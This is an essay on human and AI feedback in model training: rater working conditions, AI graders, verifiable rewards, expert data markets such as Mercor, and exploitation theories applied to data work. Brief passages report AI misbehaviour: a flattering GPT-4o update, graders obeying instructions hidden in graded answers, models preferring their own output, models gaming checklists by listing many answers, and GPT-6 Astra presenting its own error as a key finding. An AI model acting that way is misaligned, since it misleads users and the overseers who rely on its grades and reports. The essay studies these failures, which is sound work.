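In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering. Paid raters may not have been responsible. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback has led to misleading behaviour in real products, which they do not name, but they attribute it to feedback from users rather than from paid annotators. If OpenAI's update was such a case, better conditions for raters would not have prevented it.

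Users often judge answers about their own ideas or work, which gives them a personal reason to reward flattery. Raters judging answers to strangers' questions have less reason to do so, though the Anthropic data suggests that they still favour agreement. Both kinds of feedback could have affected GPT-4o, and the withdrawal alone is not enough to tell how much each contributed.

### The word "delve"

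A popular theory is that African raters gave ChatGPT its vocabulary. Alex Hern described it in a Guardian column, which AOL reprinted as *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*. He suggested that companies hired raters in countries such as Nigeria, where formal English has a slightly different vocabulary, and that the raters' choices taught the model to use it. Discussing the column in April 2024, Willison (2024) noted that articles on PubMed, a database of medical research, were using "delve" 10 to 100 times more often than a few years before.

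This combines a claim about human feedback with a claim about nationality. There is reasonable evidence for the first. Juzek and Ward had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 continue about 9,850 medical abstracts. One version had only been pretrained, and the other had also received later training, including direct preference optimization. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the first version's text and 51.4 times in the second's. The second version used 814 words significantly more often than the first, and it used 813 of those more often than the human-written abstracts did. Something in the later training evidently caused the overuse. Human preferences are a plausible cause, but the later training also taught the model to follow instructions and included safety training.

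To test whether people prefer the overused words, Juzek and Ward made 30 pairs of abstracts with similar content and length, one with many of these words and the other with few. Nine in ten of their recruits came from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia. The 213 people who passed the checks chose the version with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

Even a preference this small could matter. In the RLHF formula, it gives the favoured version a reward about 0.1 higher, and with β at 0.1, training would multiply the odds of that version by 2.6. But the preference is uncertain. The main statistical test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs. The paper's second analysis allows for differences between people and between texts, and its figures imply a margin of error of about three percentage points, which does not rule out an even split.

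The experiment also did not test "delve". Juzek and Ward had removed texts containing it or any of 20 other notorious words, because many people had already learned to dislike them. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which 201 people in India chose between abstracts with and without such words. They showed no significant preference overall, but tended to reject abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence. The researchers suspect that participants recognised it as a sign of AI writing. They also admit that forcing the words into some abstracts had made those abstracts worse.

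The claim about nationality has much less support. Neither experiment compared raters from different regions, so neither could show that Africans like these words more than Americans do. Juzek and Ward also searched collections of text from several varieties of English and did not find the words especially common in any of them. Most of these collections contain only about a million words, too few to show reliably whether a rare word is more common in one variety than another.

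The researchers suggest two other explanations. One is that raters, who tend to be young, may favor words that are coming into fashion, since almost all the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT appeared. The other is that raters who skim unfamiliar text may treat impressive words as a sign of quality. This would make the overuse of "delve" a result of working conditions, but the researchers did not vary how long people had to read.

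### What human feedback improves

Imperfect ratings can still make a model much better. The raters who trained InstructGPT disagreed with each other on more than a quarter of comparisons, but raters still clearly preferred it to GPT-3, and it invented information less often.

In the corrected reading experiment, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% with a reward model trained on the preferences of Chatbot Arena's visitors, whom nobody had trained to check facts. When given the full story, the reward model could apparently use those preferences to favour correct answers. Better information may sometimes improve a model's accuracy as much as better raters do, and one way to provide it is to give raters enough time to read the source.

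### The missing experiment

None of these studies varied raters' working conditions and then compared models trained on the resulting ratings. Mason and Watts varied pay but did not train a model. Wu deliberately corrupted labels but did not test what leads people to make bad ones. Wen and colleagues gave all the evaluators on a task the same time limit. The argument that poor conditions make worse models therefore depends on combining results from different people, tasks and decades.

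A developer could easily test the effect of time limits by giving half its raters 5 minutes for each comparison and the other half 15, at the same hourly rate. It could then train one copy of a model on each group's ratings and check both copies' answers against the facts. The difference might be large. In the earlier example, where only 40% of raters looked anything up, training made the model less accurate. If extra time raised that share to 70%, the same training would increase accuracy from 80% to 92%.

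Outsiders would struggle to run this experiment on a commercial model, because developers keep their rating data and methods private. Juzek and Ward add that ethics makes it hard for researchers to recreate underpaid and stressful work, and that sites such as Prolific rightly require decent pay. A developer could avoid the ethical problem by giving some of its existing raters more time, or paying them for reading the guidelines, and measuring whether the model improves.

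## Replacing low-paid raters with experts and AI

A developer can rely less on its raters instead of giving them more time. It can use a model to grade answers or software to check them, and pay professionals to write the questions and marking schemes. Most of these methods still need human judgement, but at a different stage and often from different people.

### AI feedback

In AI feedback, a model grades another model's answers. The developer first writes what a good answer needs, either as general principles, such as "do not present guesses as facts", or as a checklist for one question. The grading model receives the question, the answer and the checklist, and marks each item as met or not met. Software adds up the points, and the total can serve as a reward in reinforcement learning. The software can also compare two answers' totals and record the higher-scoring answer as preferred.

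How well an AI grader catches plausible errors depends largely on its checklist. If the checklist gives the real title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, even a weak model can detect a false one. If it says only that the answer must be accurate, the grader has to look up the title or rely on memory, and a model that invents titles may also accept an invented one.

The number of points each checklist item carries also matters. Suppose a checklist gives 5 points for the right dose of a drug, 3 for naming its side effects and 2 for clear language. An answer with a dangerous dose can still score 5 out of 10. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a test of AI systems on physics research, addresses this with "blocking" items, which an answer must pass whatever its score. Some of the human-written papers on which the tasks are based fail this standard. One earned every available point but missed one of its three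 blocking items. The paper may still be correct, since it was not written to fit the checklist, but a checklist that rejects its own source may also reject good answers from a model.

Three studies compared AI grading with human judgement. For *LexRubric* (2026), three legal experts and a model marked the same answers to legal questions, item by item. For *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model and two of the researchers judged GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes, with access to the official answers. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) ranked ten versions of each clinical note, using checklists written by clinicians and others written by models.

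| Study | What the grader decided | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| *LexRubric* | Whether an answer met each item | 79% of items (kappa 0.59) |
| *Beyond Case Law* | Whether an answer was correct | 88% of answers (kappa about 0.74) |
| *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* | Which of two notes was better | About 71% to 73% of pairs |

The kappa for statutes and the percentages for clinical notes were calculated from the published results, ignoring ties. The models' checklists did about as well as the clinicians' checklists, which agreed with one another on about 69% to 72% of pairs. AI feedback is therefore a reasonable substitute for one more clinician's opinion, but this does not show that either the AI or the clinicians were right.

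The results for statutes show more about how the grader handles plausible errors. Out of every 1,000 answers, the researchers judged 280 wrong, and the grader accepted only 9 of those. It also rejected 108 of the 720 they judged right, often because an answer was true but left out detail. A grader this strict would catch most convincing falsehoods, but only where someone has already written a reliable official answer. The fact-checking model that Jain and colleagues tested in 2025 had to search for its own evidence, and it was right on 87.7% of sentences.

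*Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026), a research review, concludes that a checklist written for the specific task does the most to make AI graders agree with human ones. It also warns that AI graders can change their marks from one run to the next, favour long answers and follow instructions hidden in the answer they are grading. These faults are more serious in reinforcement learning, because the model being trained has many chances to discover whatever earns a high mark.

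An AI grader may also favour its own work. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees, and that the models preferred their own output to better human work. A developer that let such a model choose between the two would train the next model on the worse answer.

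Using a more capable grader may not help. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce this bias and sometimes made it worse. However, Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, found that models judging stories only slightly favoured those written by their own model family. The size of the bias probably depends on the task. When the task is to catch factual errors, shared mistakes may matter more than favouritism, since a model that has learned a false date can accept it from any writer.

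### Verifiable rewards

With verifiable rewards, an automatic check decides whether an answer is right. The developer collects problems that have a known answer or a test, and the model tries each one several times. An attempt that passes earns 1 and one that fails earns 0. A common method then calculates

adjustment = reward for this attempt − average reward for all attempts at the same problem.

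If two of eight attempts pass, the average score is 0.25. Training then makes the two that passed more likely, with an adjustment of +0.75 each, and the six that failed less likely, with an adjustment of −0.25 each. Confidence and good style don't raise the score, whereas they are the main reason a hurried rater might accept a plausible error.

The method fails if the answer key is wrong. Suppose six attempts reach the correct answer, while two make the same mistake as the person who wrote the key. The two wrong attempts get +0.75, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the mistake.

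Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) show in *TheoPhysEval* how easily this could happen. They collected 50 unpublished problems from experts in theoretical physics to test models, not train them. Physicists usually give such answers as formulas, which can take many equivalent forms. The researchers therefore supplied values for the quantities involved, including some irrelevant ones, so that each answer became a number or series of numbers that was hard to guess. Even so, two problems turned out to leave a convention unspecified, and the researchers had to accept more than one answer.

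GPT-6 Astra, with web search, solved 49 of the 50 problems at an average cost of under $3. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. Several more of Astra's answers seemed wrong at first, but only because the experts' own solutions contained subtle errors, which the experts corrected after the researchers consulted them.

Epoch's result is a reason not to let a model overrule a person, but the physics result shows that the person can also be wrong. Physicists can settle a disagreement by redoing the calculation, but it is harder to settle which of two reports is more useful. Checking only the disagreements also misses any error that the model and the expert share. Some of the experts had used AI tools on their problems, so their solutions were not fully independent of what a model would produce.

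Other collections also have wrong answer keys. Experts audited six sets of physics problems for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) and found flaws in every set. These flaws accounted for 63% of the error cases they examined, and in many cases the model was right and the reference solution was wrong. On two of the sets, the main problem was mistakes by the automatic grader.

Checking answers against a key has limits even when the key is correct. A check on the final answer gives full marks to a model that reached it by faulty reasoning. A program can pass its tests and fail on untested cases, as happened when Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. If "I don't know" earns the same zero as a mistake, the check encourages guessing, as ordinary tests do.

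### Experts who write the questions

Developers can automatically test whether a program runs, but there is no such test of quality for much professional work, such as a financial analysis or an advertisement. According to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), AI companies have responded by paying professionals billions of dollars in total to write detailed standards for good work.

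The article follows Katya (a pseudonym), a former journalist and marketing writer who lost work to ChatGPT. She found a job through Mercor, a company that sells training data. On her first project, several hundred people made up questions that users might ask a chatbot, wrote an ideal answer to each, and then wrote a long checklist of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the result. A developer can use the ideal answers for supervised fine-tuning and give the checklists to an AI grader.

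Other projects imitate a whole job. For *APEX-Agents* (2026), a test of AI systems on office work, professionals spent 5 to 10 days producing the files for an imaginary project, then wrote tasks that used them. The 480 tasks would each take an experienced person an average of one to two hours.

Paying experts a high hourly rate can be worth it because their work is reused. Suppose a lawyer earns $400 an hour and spends three hours writing one question and its checklist, at a cost of $1,200. If an AI grader uses the checklist to mark 1,000 attempts, the lawyer's work costs $1.20 per attempt, plus computing. A rater who earns $16 an hour and spends 15 minutes on each attempt costs $4 per attempt. Unlike a rater's mistake on a single attempt, though, an error in the lawyer's checklist affects all 1,000 marks.

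An expert can catch errors that a generalist would miss, such as an outdated treatment or a court decision that does not support the argument, but a checklist covers only the mistakes its author expected. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on the length of other models' output, so 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A checklist item for "reports a clear main finding" would have rewarded this. A grader would have had to ask why the runs had failed in order to spot the error.

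Models can also exploit a checklist by listing many possible answers so that one might match. Mercor (2026) calls this "scattergunning" and changed its AI grader to give no credit for it. The change still took a good deal of human grading, as Mercor's researchers marked 1,407 checklist items by hand.

### The market for experts

Three 19-year-olds founded Mercor in 2023 to recruit engineers for technology companies. When AI developers began asking for professionals to produce training data, the company switched to recruiting them. Investors valued it at $10 billion in 2025, and Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work through it each week. Its competitors include Surge AI, Handshake AI and Micro1, and Law in Action, a legal blog, reports that LinkedIn has been testing its own marketplace. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the workers as laid-off professionals, underemployed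 writers, people with full-time jobs who want extra income, and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

Advertised pay can be very high. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, and *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) reports rates of $100 or more for specialists. Katya's first advertisement, for copywriting, promised at least $45.

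Rates also vary widely between platforms. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares median advertised rates for jobs open to US residents. On 4 December 2026, the median for law, medicine and finance was $300 at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. In a typical kind of work, the best-paying platform offered 4.35 times as much as the worst. Part of the gap may reflect different jobs, since the same category can include a surgeon and a new finance graduate. Advertised rates also leave out unpaid time and don't show how long the work will last.

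The work may not last long. Katya's first project stopped after two days, and a few days later a manager announced that it was cancelled. She had been saving for the deposit on a flat. When Mercor offered her another project on a Sunday evening, she had 45 minutes to sign the contract and join an introductory call.

The same thing happened on a much larger scale in late 2025, when Mercor closed Musen, a project for Meta that had employed more than 5,000 people at its peak. VnExpress' *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* reports that the workers analysed video for platforms such as Instagram and had expected the work to continue until December. Briefly's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers* reports that Mercor offered them a similar project at $16 an hour, $5 (about 24%) less than before. GlobalLogic's generalist raters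 started at the same rate, so Mercor, though known for its experts, evidently also sells a lot of ordinary data work. Mercor said some of the reported details were inaccurate and that its work is temporary by nature.

Bindley (2026), in *AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors' data handling*, counted at least seven class actions against Mercor by April 2026, after a data breach at another company. One plaintiff also alleges that managers encouraged workers to use real material from their own employers, as long as they redacted or slightly changed it. If true, this would help explain how a developer gets realistic files and why the employers might object.

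In May 2026 a worker sued Mercor in Texas, alleging that it treated employees as self-employed. *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit* (Morse, 2026) reports that the company asked the judge to send the case to arbitration. Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle similar claims in California, according to the law firm King & Siegel's article *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*.

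### An automatic rater at GlobalLogic

Some raters suspect that they are training their own replacement. In September 2025, WIRED reported on internal documents from GlobalLogic, which supplies raters to Google. The documents suggested that GlobalLogic was using raters' work to train a Google system to rate answers automatically, according to *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025). *Google mass layoff* (Pavithran) also describes documents about automating raters' tasks, but both articles rely on WIRED, so they do not confirm each other.

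The account is plausible, because a reward model is already an automatic rater trained on people's choices, and Google's researchers have trained a fact-checking model on human work. Trusting such a system enough to do without most of the people would be a larger step. Tom's Hardware's *Google terminates 200 AI contractors* says it was unclear whether Google's system was ready for that. If the system learned from raters who had 15 minutes for a long answer, it would also learn to miss what they tended to miss, and fewer people would be left to notice the mistakes.

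The documents do not show that automation caused the layoffs of August 2025. GlobalLogic told one worker that the project was in "ramp-down", while many workers attributed the layoffs to their complaints about pay and conditions. Google said that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors were responsible for their employees' working conditions, but did not explain the layoffs. In the same month as WIRED's report, Elon Musk's xAI cut more than 500 data annotators, about a third of that team, and gave a clearer reason, indicating that it wanted more specialists instead.

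### What is left for workers in poorer countries

Simple comparisons of everyday answers in English are probably the easiest rating work to replace, because AI graders can agree with people about as often as people agree with one another. It is harder to tell how many jobs AI graders have already eliminated in Africa or Asia, because there is no reliable count of data workers and the best-known job losses, such as those at Sama, have other explanations.

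Work in local languages should last longer, because models have less text to learn from in many of these languages and a developer who does not speak the language can't easily tell when an AI grader is wrong. AITraining.jobs lists separate rates for different languages, so platforms still advertise for this knowledge. But work about people in poorer countries does not always go to workers there. On her second project, Katya rated chatbot conversations that seemed to come mostly from people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising English.

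Developers such as Anthropic still pay people to test safety, because each new model may have weaknesses that older tests don't reveal. Companies also still need people to label images and video. Musen and Sama's work on smart-glasses recordings both show recent demand for people to watch video, but the work was insecure. Mercor closed Musen, and Meta ended its contract with Sama. Safety testing and video work can also expose workers to the most disturbing material, so the remaining jobs are not necessarily better.

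The gains from expert work seem unlikely to reach most of these workers. Even the $24 an hour at Volga Partners is about 20 times what platform workers in Egypt earned on average in 2024. Lack of education only partly explains this, because most of those Egyptians had a degree. Some expertise is tied to a country, such as a licence to practise American law, and a client may have good reason to hire experts in that country.

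Mathematics and physics, however, are the same everywhere. Eight of the 19 institutions listed in Chandra and colleagues' paper are in India, and physicists there supplied many of the problems used to test the most advanced models. They took part as researchers, not as hired data workers, but people with their knowledge could do the best-paid scientific work on these platforms if it were open to them at the same rate.

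## Whether the work is exploitative

A data worker in Kenya or Egypt often earns far less than an American does for similar work, but may still earn more than in any other job available. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether an employer can exploit someone who gains from the job, usually with sweatshops as their example.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001, revised 2022) defines exploitation as taking unfair advantage of someone. In one of its examples, a seller charges a hiker lost in the desert $1,000 for a bottle of water. The hiker benefits from the sale, but less than at a fair price. Whether a company exploits its data workers therefore depends on what a fair deal would give them, and the main accounts of exploitation disagree about that.

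### Taking unfair advantage

The small share of OpenAI's price that reached Sama's labellers does not prove exploitation on its own, because one side can get most of the gain from a deal without exploiting the other. Suppose an employer gets $10 an hour of value from a worker who needs $2 an hour to survive, and pays $3. The job creates a gain of $8 an hour, and the employer keeps $7 of it, which looks exploitative. But if the hiker values her life at $1 million, she gets 99.9% of the gain from the sale, and nobody would say that she exploits the seller.

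*Exploitation*, by the political scientist Alan Wertheimer, is about deals that both sides accept and gain from. Wertheimer thinks a fair price is what something would fetch in a competitive market where both sides are well informed and neither is under undue pressure. In the 17th century, John Locke similarly thought a merchant could charge the going rate for an anchor, even if that rate was high, but could not use a ship's distress to charge £5,000 for a £100 anchor.

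On this account, data work would show signs of exploitation if advertisements misled people about pay, companies hid risks from workers, or a buyer had so few rivals that it could hold wages down. A company could also take advantage of workers' sudden difficulty. To judge Mercor's lower offer to its former Musen workers, for example, one would need to know whether $16 an hour was the going rate or whether people accepted it only because they had just lost their income.

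A wage can pass Wertheimer's test and still be very low. Snyder's *Needs Exploitation* (2008) points out that where many unskilled people need work, wages can fall below what they need to live on, even in a well-functioning market. Wertheimer accepts this, and he thinks it unreasonable to expect one employer to make up for a whole society's injustices in a single deal.

### Failing to meet workers' needs

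Snyder starts from a general duty to help people meet their basic needs. We can usually choose whom to help and how much. But an employer that profits from workers who rely on their jobs has a specific duty to those workers, and must give up as much of its gain as is reasonable until they can live decently.

This duty is weaker when a worker relies less on the job, so someone who hires a neighbour's child to wash a car does not owe the child health insurance. Owners may keep enough for a good life, though not for luxuries, and a company does not have to pay so much that it goes out of business. In Snyder's example, Debbie makes cheap widgets and would have to close if she raised wages. Debbie does not exploit her workers if she does what she can afford, such as providing cheap, healthy food or campaigning for wage rules that would also bind her competitors.

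On Snyder's account, whether work is exploitative depends on how far workers rely on the job, whether it pays enough to live on, and whether the company could pay more. Sama's staff worked full time for less than a living wage, but Sama could say it was in Debbie's position, because clients could move the work to a cheaper firm. OpenAI and Meta could have paid more, but they did not employ the workers. Because outsourcing separates the employer from the company that could pay more, Snyder's account, which is about employers, has to be extended to cover clients. That seems reasonable when a client controls the work as closely as Meta reportedly did at Sama.

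What platforms owe their workers is harder to judge, because some workers depend on them more than others. Most of the Egyptians in the survey by Raymond and colleagues worked on platforms only part-time, so a platform would usually owe them less than a full-time employer would. Outlier would owe more to the people in Europe who rely on it for most of their income.

Hidalgo (2013), in *Do Employers Have Obligations to Pay Their Workers a Living Wage?*, argues that Snyder's appeal to dependence fails. If dependence just means that a worker relies on a wage, Hidalgo says, it does not create a duty to pay a living wage. Hungry people rely on a grocer, who profits from them, but few would say that the grocer must feed those who cannot pay. If "dependence" already means that the employer ought to support the worker, the argument is circular. Snyder needs a further reason why the employer, and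 not the state, should make up the difference between the market wage and a living wage.

### Domination

The philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis thinks both of these accounts focus too much on what workers receive. In *How exploiters dominate* (2019), he calls exploitation "a dividend of servitude", a benefit that powerful people gain by making vulnerable people serve them. A company dominates workers when it gets them to treat its power over them as a reason to obey. It exploits them when it does this to enrich itself.

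Applying this account to data work means looking at who can change the rules. A platform that can cut pay or close an account without giving a reason has great power over anyone who needs the income. If workers accept a pay cut because they fear losing their accounts, the platform is profiting from that power. Advance notice, a right of appeal or a good alternative job would reduce the problem, but higher pay would not remove it.

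Richard Arneson, another philosopher, objects that profiting from someone's vulnerability is wrong only if the terms are unfair. The encyclopedia's example is a shopkeeper who sells a hungry customer a sandwich at a normal price. Vrousalis (2016) replies that Arneson's fairness account misses real cases of exploitation and makes "exploitation" another name for unfairness.

The domination account may also cover too much. Vrousalis's book *Exploitation as Domination* argues that servitude is inherent to capitalism, even between consenting adults. If so, OpenAI's highly paid engineers are in servitude too, and the account does little to distinguish data work from other jobs unless it allows for degrees of domination. Most people seem to consider both power and fairness when they judge exploitation. Ferguson's *The Left and Right Share a Moral Theory of Exploitation* describes a study in which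 people across the political spectrum understood exploitation as the unjust use of power to secure unequal outcomes.

### Unjust structures and shared responsibility

An employer may treat its workers as well as it can while bad laws and high unemployment keep their pay low. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young argued in 2004 that people who benefit from unjust institutions share a "political responsibility" to reform them. As Snyder summarises the argument, this responsibility concerns what people should change rather than who is to blame. It is greatest for those with the closest connection to the injustice, the most power to change it and the most privilege.

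On Young's account, the relevant facts are therefore about the whole industry, such as whether trade rules or weak labour laws hold wages down, who benefits, and who could change this. A chatbot user has a little of this responsibility, while a developer that chooses the suppliers and sets the price has much more, as does a government that writes the labour law. Young's account fits outsourced work better than Snyder's own because it does not need to identify one employer who owes the money. But sharing responsibility this widely also makes it easier for each company to wait for the others to act.

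A deal can arise from an injustice without being exploitative. Suppose an arsonist burns down a house and a builder charges the owner the normal price to rebuild it. The builder profits from the injustice, but the philosopher Matt Zwolinski argues that this does not exploit the owner. Similarly, even if unemployment in Kenya has unjust causes, that would not be enough to show that every company hiring there exploits its workers.

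### The colonial critique

Some researchers and workers see data work as a continuation of colonial relations, in which poorer countries supply labour and richer ones keep most of the benefit. Pidoux and colleagues borrow the term "digital apartheid" from the AI security researcher El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi. They note that companies often choose places where labour is cheap and where they have historical ties, as French companies do in Madagascar.

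They also look at who benefits from the finished product. African moderators do distressing work to remove violent posts mainly for English-speaking markets in richer countries, following rules written for those markets. Their own communities get little protection, because social media platforms provide little or no moderation in many African languages, even where posts have incited violence, as in the Tigray region of Ethiopia.

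Evidence of a colonial relationship would be stronger if companies sent the work to their country's former colonies, paid people less because of where they live, or kept the skilled jobs and the decisions in richer countries. Foreign clients and low wages are not enough to establish one. The French trade with Madagascar, a former French colony, fits well. Kenya fits less neatly because it was a British colony and its best-known clients are American, although colonial rule helps explain why so many Kenyans speak English. The evidence supports a division of labour by country better than it supports the comparison with apartheid, under which the law assigned rights by race.

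History could also help to define a fair wage. The philosopher Hillel Steiner holds that exploitation occurs when, because of an earlier injustice, one side gains more and the other less than they otherwise would have. This explains why colonialism might matter to a labeller's pay today. But as Snyder says of similar proposals, nobody can work out what a particular worker would earn without such injustices. The colonial critique is more useful for deciding what governments and industries should change than for setting one company's wages.

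### The defence of low-paid work

Zwolinski (2007), in *Sweatshops, Choice, and Exploitation*, argues for leaving such jobs alone. Most sweatshop workers choose their jobs, even though their other options are poor. Their choice is strong evidence that they consider the job their best option, so taking it away would probably harm them. It would probably also violate their autonomy, because deciding how to support a family is central to a person's life. Harming workers or violating their autonomy is wrong, other things being equal.

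Choices matter even when someone has unjustly limited them. Zwolinski imagines a kidnapper who asks a captive which of two meals she prefers and then gives her the other. Her choice was far from free, but ignoring it wrongs her again. Similarly, poverty may leave a worker with few options, but that does not entitle outsiders to remove the best of them.

Zwolinski argues against outsiders who would ban the work, boycott its products or impose standards that eliminate jobs. He does not try to show that the employers behave well, or even acceptably, and he has no objection to someone setting up a better employer to compete for the workers.

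The argument applies easily to data work. When Sama ended its OpenAI project, supposedly to spare staff from disturbing text, one worker recalled telling managers that they needed the income.

### The randomised trial at Sama

Choices are only indirect evidence that a job helps people, but a trial in Nairobi measured the benefit directly. *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya* (Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft, 2021) followed 1,115 applicants to a free digital skills course. The applicants were between 18 and 35, had finished secondary school and spoke English. About 60% were unemployed.

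The researchers randomly assigned 281 of them to a control group that did not get a place, 286 to a group that got only the course, and 548 to a group that got the course and a referral for a job at Sama. The course took five hours a day for ten days. A referral did not guarantee a job, and only about half of the people referred ever worked at Sama, mostly labelling images and other data. The researchers interviewed people by telephone after about 16 months and again about two and a half years after the start.

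| Results after about two and a half years | Control group | Effect of training and a referral | Effect of training alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly earnings | 13,440 shillings | 37% higher | No clear difference |
| Unemployment | 30% | 10 percentage points lower | No clear difference |
| Hours worked per week | 27.3 | 6 hours more | No clear difference |

Earnings in the referral group were 60% higher among women and 26% higher among men. People in the group also rated their lives half a point higher on a scale from 0 to 10. Their savings were 58.8% higher, according to J-PAL's summary of the trial, *The Impact of Tech-Training and Job Referrals for Youth in Kenya*. When Kenya introduced Covid restrictions in March 2020, earnings fell in the control group but held up in the referral group, because Sama's staff could work from home.

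The 37% gain is an average for the whole group, including people whom Sama never hired. If the entire gain went to the half who did get a job there, their earnings rose by about 74%. The 37% estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from roughly 15% to 59%. Part of the gain also came from longer hours, as average earnings per hour worked rose by only about 12%.

The course alone did not clearly help. After 16 months, people who had received only training were doing slightly worse than the control group, and on one measure of earnings the difference was statistically significant. Atkin and colleagues suspect that the course raised hopes of a technology job and that people turned down other work while they waited for one. By the final survey, the men had recovered. The women still seemed to be earning less than women in the control group, though that difference could be due to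 chance. Training people for data work may therefore do little for them unless someone is hiring.

Sama was a partner in the study and supplied the course, the applicants and the jobs. It was growing at the time, and for three months a large client contract created so much demand for staff that everyone who got a place on the course also got a referral, which is why the referral group is so large. The researchers allowed for the month in which people joined, but a referral to a firm with less work would presumably be worth less. People in the referral group were much harder to reach for the survey at 16 months, so the later results are more reliable.

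The trial began in 2017, before chatbot rating existed on any scale, so the jobs were different from the ones at issue now. Its results cannot show whether the income would make up for months of reading about child abuse. It also compared people who had a chance of a Sama job with people who did not. If Sama would otherwise have hired other applicants, some of the gain came at their expense.

Even so, the trial is good evidence for Zwolinski's claim that taking away such a job would make the worker poorer. It doesn't show whether the job is fair, because a job that raises someone's income by 74% might have raised it by 100% on fairer terms.

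### Whether a beneficial deal can still be wrong

In *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, Faraci imagines an owner who offers a worker a wage too low to meet basic needs. The owner could pay more and still make a profit. The worker has no better option and gains from the job. Many people would say the owner does something wrong.

Defenders reply with the nonworseness claim, which holds that if a company has the right not to hire someone, it cannot be worse to hire that person on terms that both accept and benefit from, provided nobody else suffers. Zwolinski thinks it odd to put more blame on companies that help some poor people than on those that help none. *The Value of Fairness and the Wrong of Wage Exploitation* (2020) notes that Wertheimer introduced the nonworseness claim but rejected it.

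Critics answer that starting a relationship can create new duties. A man may be free not to marry, but if he marries, he has to treat his wife fairly. Defenders can accept this about marriage but deny that employment is similar. Snyder tries to weaken the intuition behind the claim by imagining three employers who could all afford to pay a living wage in a poor country. Samir pays it, Ricardo pays barely enough to survive on, and Quinton invests elsewhere, partly because he dislikes people of a different skin colour. Only Ricardo exploits anyone, but Quinton's attitude may well be worse. We can therefore criticise Ricardo without suggesting that he should have behaved like Quinton.

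The nonworseness claim is that underpaying people is no worse than ignoring them. Even if this were true, it would not necessarily excuse the employer, because ignoring them may be worse than we thought.

The defenders' stronger answer is about consequences, mainly that a legal minimum wage could lead companies to dismiss workers or move. That worry is realistic for data work, which clients can easily move elsewhere. In *The ethical and economic case against sweatshop labor*, Powell and Zwolinski (2012) respond to a decade of criticism and distinguish between ways of trying to change employers' behaviour. They think the two sides could agree on more of these than people had realised.

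Faraci argues that someone can accept much of this and still think the owner acts wrongly. What an employer owes its workers is a separate question from what outsiders should do about it, so an employer may have a duty to pay more even where a law forcing it to would backfire. The risk to jobs also depends on the reform. Doubling the wages of Sama's labellers would have cost OpenAI very little, and telling applicants what they will have to read costs almost nothing.

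### What data workers object to

Zwolinski treats workers' choices as evidence of what they want, and what they say is evidence too. In an interview published by the AI Now Institute, Joan Kinyua, the founding president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, described people who worked a full month without pay and had nobody to complain to (Kinyua, 2026, *Human Capital*). She also described 18-hour days, and a man who moved his children to a better area whenever he had work and back to a slum whenever it ended.

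Kinyua compares Kenya's young, educated, English-speaking workers to a cake. "I am the cake," she says, and she accuses the president of giving it away to technology companies when he could sell it at a high price. Her argument is close to the colonial critique, but she places much of the blame on her own government. She also wants Kenya to charge more for the work, not to stop doing it.

She wants to know which company she is working for and what the technology will do, and to talk to the people building it. One of her colleagues works for Tech for Animals, which explains the purpose of its AI and includes him in decisions. This made him realise how badly other companies had treated them. She also asks for normal hours, holidays, money for hospital bills and an end to arbitrary account closures.

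Pidoux and colleagues found the same attitude in the African Content Moderators Union, whose members object to the conditions rather than the work itself. Of the 63 people who answered a question about problems at work, 56 complained of low pay and 47 of sudden termination. Campaigners and former moderators are probably more critical than the average data worker, and some people who work through platforms value their freedom. But people can choose a job because it is better than their alternatives and still want its terms improved.

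### Four facts about data work

The four philosophers were not writing about data work, but their accounts can be applied to its most common problems.

| | Unfair advantage (Wertheimer) | Unmet needs (Snyder) | Domination (Vrousalis) | Unjust structures (Young) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low pay relative to the value produced | Only if pay is below a fair market wage | If people who rely on the job cannot live on it and the company could pay more | Only if the company gains by its power over workers | If unjust institutions keep pay low |
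| Unpaid time | If the company hides it, or it takes pay below a fair market wage | If it leaves workers unable to meet their needs | If workers accept it for fear of losing work | If weak laws allow it |
| Undisclosed disturbing content | Yes, because workers lack information | If it damages their health | If the company uses its power to keep them in the job | If institutions let companies hide it |
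| Dismissal without appeal | Only if informed workers with other options would refuse such terms | If it cuts off income they rely on and the company could avoid this | Yes, if the company profits from the threat | If workers have no legal protection |

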